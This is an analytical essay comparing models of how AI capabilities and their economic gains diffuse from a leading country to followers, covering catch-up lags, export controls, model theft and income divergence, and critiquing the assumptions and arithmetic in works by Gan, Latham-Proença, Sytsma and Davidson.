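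Assumptions about the follower affect how far a leader can safely slow down. In Gan's model, the follower eventually overtakes the leader if the leader advances more slowly than the follower would through its own research at the same capability. At full speed, the leader devotes half its computing to capability research. With the fitted follower, it could cut that to 0.86 percent and still stay ahead indefinitely. If the follower instead did as much research as a fifth of the leader's computing would allow, the leader would need to devote about 10 percent to stay ahead.

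The AI Futures Project suggested leaving companies 5 percent for capability research, and assumed that their safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5 percent would. Together, these would be far more than enough in the first case but barely enough in the second. A leader that fell below the threshold would not lose its position immediately, so a short slowdown might still be safe.

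Agreements between countries are similarly sensitive to the division between copying and research. Gan considers a pause in which each country could secretly resume research, and asks how long both would be willing to pay for enough monitoring to deter this. They would do so until month 18.9 in the main example, but only until month 2.5 with the follower in the third row of the table, and never with the follower in the last row. These dates also depend on national payoffs that Gan chose without evidence.

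### What changes when someone is behind

Including a follower can reverse a conclusion about policy. One rule in Gan's simulations caps the leader's monthly risk of catastrophe, so the leader slows down when development becomes more dangerous. If the follower is ignored, the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. If the follower races, the rule raises the probability that either country causes a catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. The leader slows down late in the takeoff, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level without a cap.

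The reversal depends on the assumption that the danger ends for everyone when the first country completes its takeoff. If the follower's AI can still cause a catastrophe after that, the probability of one is 99 percent with or without the cap. All these probabilities start from the AI Futures Project's example of a 75 percent risk, so they are useful for comparing rules within the model but not as forecasts.

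A government could also try to keep a follower further behind. In Gan's simulation, slowing the follower's research by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the diffusion parameter δ lengthens it to 14.9. Gan treats these as separate interventions, with chip export controls mainly affecting research and better security mainly affecting diffusion.

A follower's own research and its learning from the leader may not be separate in practice. Griffith and colleagues found that industries that did more research also learned faster from the leader. Under the simple formula, with a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, a 10 percent cut in the follower's research adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. If the cut also made diffusion 10 percent slower, it would add 1.3 months. Gan may therefore underestimate how much chip controls would delay a follower,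 even if the rest of the model is right.

Gan's model may also overstate how secure the leader's position is, because diffusion in it is gradual. It has no equivalent of the theft in *AI 2027*, where China gets a complete AI model at once. After such a theft, the follower would match the stolen model no matter how small δ had been, and the leader would be ahead only by the progress it had made since. The AI Futures Project thinks that American companies are far from being able to protect their models against a determined government. If that is right, a single theft could eliminate the year that China supposedly needs to catch up.

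## Adoption lags in forecasts of AI's economic effects

Two economic models from 2026 apply historical technology lags to the spread of AI across economies. In *Catch-up growth after AI*, Latham-Proença (2026) uses these lags to estimate how far poorer countries' incomes would fall behind if AI sped up growth in the richest economies. In a report on decisive economic advantage, Sytsma uses figures for older technologies to examine whether one economic bloc could permanently pull away from another. Technology lags lead to income gaps in both models. The gap eventually stops widening in Latham-Proença's model, but it can be self-reinforcing in Sytsma's.

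### The same path, ten years later

Latham-Proença wrote his model for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. An economy's output depends on many tasks, and firms give a task to a machine once the machine does it more cheaply than a person. Machines of a given quality get cheaper at a steady rate, so they take over harder and harder tasks. Poorer countries pay more to finance and power machines, and the labour that the machines replace is cheaper there, so each task switches later. If the cost of machines relative to labour is *R* times as high in the poorer country as at the frontier, and machine costs halve every *H* years, the delay is

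*D* = *H* log₂ *R*.

With a tenfold disadvantage and a halving time of three years, the delay *D* is about ten years. It is the same for every task, so the poorer country's automation follows the frontier's path *D* years later.

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), the blog post that accompanies the model, gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It is worth buying in Seattle if it replaces a worker who costs $65,000 a year, but not in Lilongwe, where a worker costs $2,000. If the robot's cost halved every three years, it would take almost 14 years to become cheaper than the worker in Lilongwe. This probably overstates the typical delay, because workers in poor countries tend to produce less in a year, and firms compare the cost of the same amount of work.

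The second half of the model converts automation into growth. Income at the frontier grows 2 percent a year at first and 18 percent a year after 15 years, when machines do everything. Let *b*(*t*) be the extra growth due to AI, and compare a poorer country with an identical one that has no delay. At time *t*, the delayed country has received only the extra growth that the other one had received by *t* − *D*, so

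ln(income without delay/income with delay) = ∫ *b*(*s*) d*s*, from *t* − *D* to *t*.

The ratio keeps growing until both countries have finished automating, which takes 25 years. From then on, extra growth is a constant *B* throughout the last *D* years, the integral is *BD*, and

income ratio = *e*^(*BD*).

With *B* at 16 percentage points and *D* at ten years, this is *e*^1.6, or 4.95.

The 4.95 figure compares a poorer country with itself, not with the frontier. The model also gives poorer countries slightly faster ordinary growth, 2.5 percent a year, so the ratio of frontier income to theirs would rise by a factor of 4.4. According to Coefficient Giving, Britain's GDP per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, so a similar widening between those two countries took two centuries.

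The table, calculated from the formula, shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. The first column gives the share of today's human tasks that machines eventually take over.

| Tasks automated | Extra growth | Ratio, *D* = 5 years | Ratio, *D* = 10 years | Ratio, *D* = 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.7 points | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 75% | 10.1 points | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 16 points | 2.2 | 5.0 | 25 |

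The growth assumption is at least as uncertain as the lag. Latham-Proença took the 18 percent growth rate from a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and describes it as a benchmark, not an estimate. In their model, each unit of machine capital produces half a unit of output a year, and a tenth of the capital wears out. The economy invests 56 percent of its output, so it grows by 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 18 percent. If it invested only 25 percent, growth would be 2.5 percent, and the delay would hardly matter.

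### Where the ten years come from

Latham-Proença based *D* on Comin and Mestieri's estimates of adoption lags and usage intensity. He measured the lag from when the frontier economies adopt a technology rather than from its invention, so he used the difference between early adopters (the tenth percentile of countries' lags) and late adopters (the ninetieth).

| Technology | Early adopters | Late adopters | Difference |
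|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 3 years | 9 years | 6 years |
| Personal computers | 11 years | 17 years | 6 years |
| Mobile phones | 11 years | 19 years | 8 years |

He then adds "a few years", for a total of about ten, because poorer countries also use a technology less after it arrives. He gives no calculation for this addition. He checks the total against the cost formula, which also gives ten years, but he assumes both the tenfold disadvantage and the three-year halving time.

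The six to eight years are the difference between countries near the two extremes. By Comin and Mestieri's fitted trends, the average non-Western country got a technology invented in 1983 only about three years after the average Western one. So for a typical developing country, most of the ten years would have to come from lighter use, which Latham-Proença had no direct way to convert into years. The differences could also be underestimated if short records leave out the slowest adopters, as they did in Comin and Hobijn's data.

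Smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of Sub-Saharan Africa, and they are much cheaper than the robots and power supplies that automation would need. Latham-Proença considers lags of 15 or 20 years plausible. Ten years is thus a reasonable round number for the lag in AI use in poorer countries, but it has not been measured. It doesn't apply to the gap between Chinese and American developers, because he counts China as part of the frontier.

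### Lighter use, cheaper machines and higher stakes

Using less of a technology forever is different from using it late, as Latham-Proença acknowledges. Suppose machines eventually take over every task at the frontier but only 75 percent of today's human tasks in a poorer country. By his formula, the frontier would grow 18 percent a year and the poorer country 12.1 percent. Their income ratio would double about every 12 years indefinitely, which no value of *D* can reproduce, because a pure delay leaves the ratio constant after year 25. He calls his few extra years a conservative approximation, which is right if the gap in use is permanent and automation determines growth as it does in his model. In Comin and Mestieri's model, by contrast, a constant gap in intensity lowers a country's income without permanently lowering its growth rate.

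Faster progress in machines would shorten both the transition and the lag. In the cost model, the ratio of the lag to the length of the transition depends on the countries' relative costs and on how much tasks differ in difficulty, but not on how fast machine costs fall. In the central case, the lag is 10 years and the transition takes 15 years. If machine costs fell three times as fast, the lag would be 3.3 years and the transition would take 5 years, so the income ratio would be 1.7 instead of 4.95.

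Here the follower stays behind by a constant factor of ten in relative cost, so its lag in years shrinks as the frontier speeds up. Latham-Proença also calculated the loss for a five-year transition with the lag held at ten years, and found it almost 50 percent larger than in the central case. He calls that combination "internally strained", but it could still happen if the lag came from how long it takes to build power lines or train engineers, since neither has to speed up when machines get cheaper.

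His third objection is that historical lags come from technologies with ordinary payoffs, such as tractors and telephones. A country that could raise its growth by 16 percentage points would have much more reason to hurry. This incentive would shorten the lag if countries adopted slowly in the past because they had little to gain. It would help less if countries lack electricity, skills or foreign currency, or if manufacturers sell scarce machines to high-wage countries first. Comin and Mestieri's estimates do not separate these causes, so they cannot show how much the lag would shrink.

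The model also has no mechanism for closing the gap after 25 years. If the boost to growth is temporary, the gap closes anyway, because the poorer country receives the rest of its boost after the frontier has slowed down. If the boost lasts, the poorer country can catch up only by growing faster than the frontier. Latham-Proença thinks this would require growth to depend on ideas that anyone can copy freely, but he expects most of the gains during the transition to come through expensive machines.

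### When a lead feeds on itself

Sytsma models a leader and a follower with separate gaps in technology, use and hardware. Let *x* be the leader's advantage in the quality of its technology, *z* its advantage in how intensively it uses AI, *h* its advantage in hardware and *y* its advantage in income, all in logarithms. The leader begins with a head start of 3 to 24 months, and once that has faded,

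d*x*/d*t* = λ₁*x* + β min(*z*, *h*),

d*z*/d*t* = λ₂*z* + ρ*x* − τ max(*z* − *h*, 0),

d*h*/d*t* = λ₃*h* + μ*y*.

A negative λ tends to close the gap, but the other terms can widen it. Developers learn from wider use and improve the technology (β), better technology attracts more use (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). The τ term restrains use when it exceeds what the hardware can support. If investment responds quickly, *y* is *x* + *z* when hardware is plentiful and *x* + *h* when it is scarce.

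| Parameter | Range per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁, technology gap | −0.30 to 0.50 | Research knowledge loses about 15% of its value a year; forecasts of automated AI research for the upper end |
| λ₂, gap in use | −0.36 to −0.09 | Smartphone adoption went from 10% to 50% in four years |
| λ₃, hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 | Chip factories take 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, data centres 1.25 to 5.5 |
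| μ, income to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Cloud spending in 2025; a wartime mobilisation |
| β and ρ, learning and use | 0 to 1 | No historical data |

None of these sources measures how quickly one economy closes a gap with another. The 15 percent figure comes from work on how research loses its value, including a study of patent renewals. Research can lose value because rivals have copied it or because something better has replaced it, and only copying is diffusion. The smartphone figure describes how use spreads within a population. Construction times are also a weak guide, because a follower that builds as quickly as the leader but starts later remains behind.

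From these equations Sytsma derives when a lead can grow even though λ₁ is negative. Suppose first that hardware is plentiful. The technology gap widens if β*z* is greater than −λ₁*x*, and the gap in use widens if ρ*x* is greater than −λ₂*z*. Both can happen at once only if

βρ > λ₁λ₂.

For example, suppose λ₁ is −0.14 and λ₂ is −0.17, so that the gaps would halve on their own in about five and four years, respectively. If β and ρ are equal, the lead grows once each exceeds about 0.15. At that value, a leader that uses AI 2.7 times as intensively as its follower gains about 16 percent a year in relative technology quality through learning. Nobody has measured β or ρ, and most of the range from 0 to 1 is above the threshold.

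When hardware is scarce, the leader must also turn its income into hardware fast enough, and the condition becomes βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ). If λ₃ is −0.2 and λ₁ is still −0.14, μ has to exceed 0.025 even with β at its maximum of 1, which on Sytsma's scale means spending about 2.5 percent of GDP on AI infrastructure. He puts cloud spending in late 2025 at a few tenths of a percent of world GDP, so this route to dominance would require much higher spending.

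### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from these ranges. In 21 percent, the gaps eventually closed. In 51 percent, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining 28 percent, incomes also diverged, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gaps closed. With quick investment, a hundredfold gap emerged in 46 percent of runs with a 3-month head start and 62 percent of runs with a 24-month head start.

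These shares depend heavily on the range chosen for λ₁. About five-eighths of that range is positive, and in the model a positive λ₁, which Sytsma identifies with an intelligence explosion, always causes divergence. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ₁. The other 82 were among the roughly 1,500 runs in which technology should have diffused. The leader's investment in hardware drove 80 of these, and the loop between learning and use drove two. A lead can therefore become overwhelming without an intelligence explosion in this model, but that happened in only about one in twenty of the runs without one.

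Sytsma derives the upper limit for λ₁ from a forecast that the efficiency of AI software, which doubles every six months, would improve three to six times as fast once AI automated the research. He takes a fourfold speed-up, counts half of it as relevant to technology quality, and assumes that the leader keeps a quarter of the advantage after diffusion. This gives 0.53 a year, which he rounds to 0.5.

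However, that is a difference between two growth rates, so it should add about 0.5 to *x* each year. Using it as λ₁ makes *x* grow exponentially instead. Suppose the leader starts 2.7 times ahead, so that *x* is 1. Adding 0.5 a year for ten years brings *x* to 6, a roughly 400-fold lead, while growth at a rate of 0.5 brings it to 148, a lead too large to be meaningful. The leader ends up far ahead either way, but the simulations probably exaggerate how quickly an intelligence explosion would produce extreme income gaps.

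Sytsma notes that the gap would also stay finite if followers caught up faster as they fell further behind. In his equations, the follower closes a constant share of the logarithmic gap. Under the Nelson–Phelps equation, a large gap would raise the follower's growth much more.

In the model, restrictions on the leader can work if they come before the gap is too wide and there is no intelligence explosion. Sytsma simulated a package that slows the leader's technology, learning and hardware growth once the leader is five times as rich as the follower. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6 percent of runs with one.

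### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson asked whether a country could come to dominate the world economy simply by growing faster, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay whose conclusions he calls tentative. If AI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to make more workers, which produce more output. In his formula, output at time *t* is

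*Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is initial output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is then *k* times current output, so larger economies grow faster. Suppose that one economy produces 60 percent of world output and another produces 40 percent. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only 2.5-fold, and the larger produces 86 percent of the total.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries producing the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States' share above half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. No country makes everything it needs, so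 breaking off trade would be costly, but a country that doubled its output every year might recover quickly.

Davidson considers diffusion the strongest objection to the idea that a leader could outgrow the rest. Followers could copy methods, distill models, or buy a robot and take it apart. Competing American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. He imagines German workers following instructions from American AI systems to build advanced robots in German factories. The robots and much of the knowledge of how to make them would then be in Germany. He concludes that a leader probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a coordinated effort to block diffusion, most plausibly by the United States and its allies against authoritarian countries.

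A commenter on the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks would largely stop once AI systems replaced human researchers, so a head start of years, or perhaps months, might be enough for even a small country. This is plausible for training methods, but it does not address Davidson's point about robots and services sold abroad. A leading country that sold neither would give up income and some of the foreign labour and factories that would make its AI valuable.

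### Five years or six months

How hard a leader would have to work to block diffusion depends on its speed. Through diffusion alone, a gap halves in about five years at Sytsma's illustrative rate of 0.14 a year, but in about six and a half months at Gan's rate of 10.6 percent a month, which is about nine times as fast. Uncertainty within each model cannot explain the difference. The fastest diffusion Sytsma simulated still gives a half-life of 2.3 years, while the lags of four to eight months that the AI Futures Project considered plausible imply half-lives of about 3 to 10 months in Gan's simple formula.

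Sytsma's and Gan's gaps are of different kinds. Sytsma describes *x* as the quality of a bloc's AI systems, but in his production equation *x* raises the productivity of all labour, including human labour, so closing a gap in *x* means changing how an economy works. Gan's gap is only between the capabilities of two countries' best AI. Evidence from ordinary industries shows a similar contrast between productivity and knowledge. In the table, the half-life for Mansfield's survey assumes random delays with a mean of one year.

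| What the follower gains | Source | Half-life of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity in manufacturing | Griffith and colleagues | 6 to 10 years |
| Technology quality of an economic bloc | Sytsma | About 5 years |
| Knowledge of how a rival's product works | Mansfield | About 8 months |
| AI capability | Gan | About 6.5 months |

In ordinary industry, then, rivals' knowledge catches up roughly 8 to 15 times as fast as their productivity. That is enough to explain the ninefold difference between the rates in Sytsma and Gan without assuming that AI ideas spread unusually fast. Neither rate comes from measured diffusion, however, so the comparison does not confirm them. AI capability also requires more than knowledge, so Mansfield's survey may overstate how fast rivals catch up in AI.

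The observed lag between developers gives some reason to doubt that the slower diffusion rate, 0.14 a year, applies to them. If Chinese developers stayed seven months behind a steadily advancing frontier and diffusion closed the gap at only that rate, their own research would have to account for about 92 percent of their progress. That is possible, but hard to reconcile with how much they seem to gain from published methods and from distilling American models.

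Using the slower rate in a takeoff forecast might not make the leader's position look safer. If a follower is six months behind and diffusion closes the gap at 0.14 a year, the follower must be doing nearly all of its research itself. It would then catch up about 6.2 months after the leader stopped, rather than the twelve months Gan assumed.
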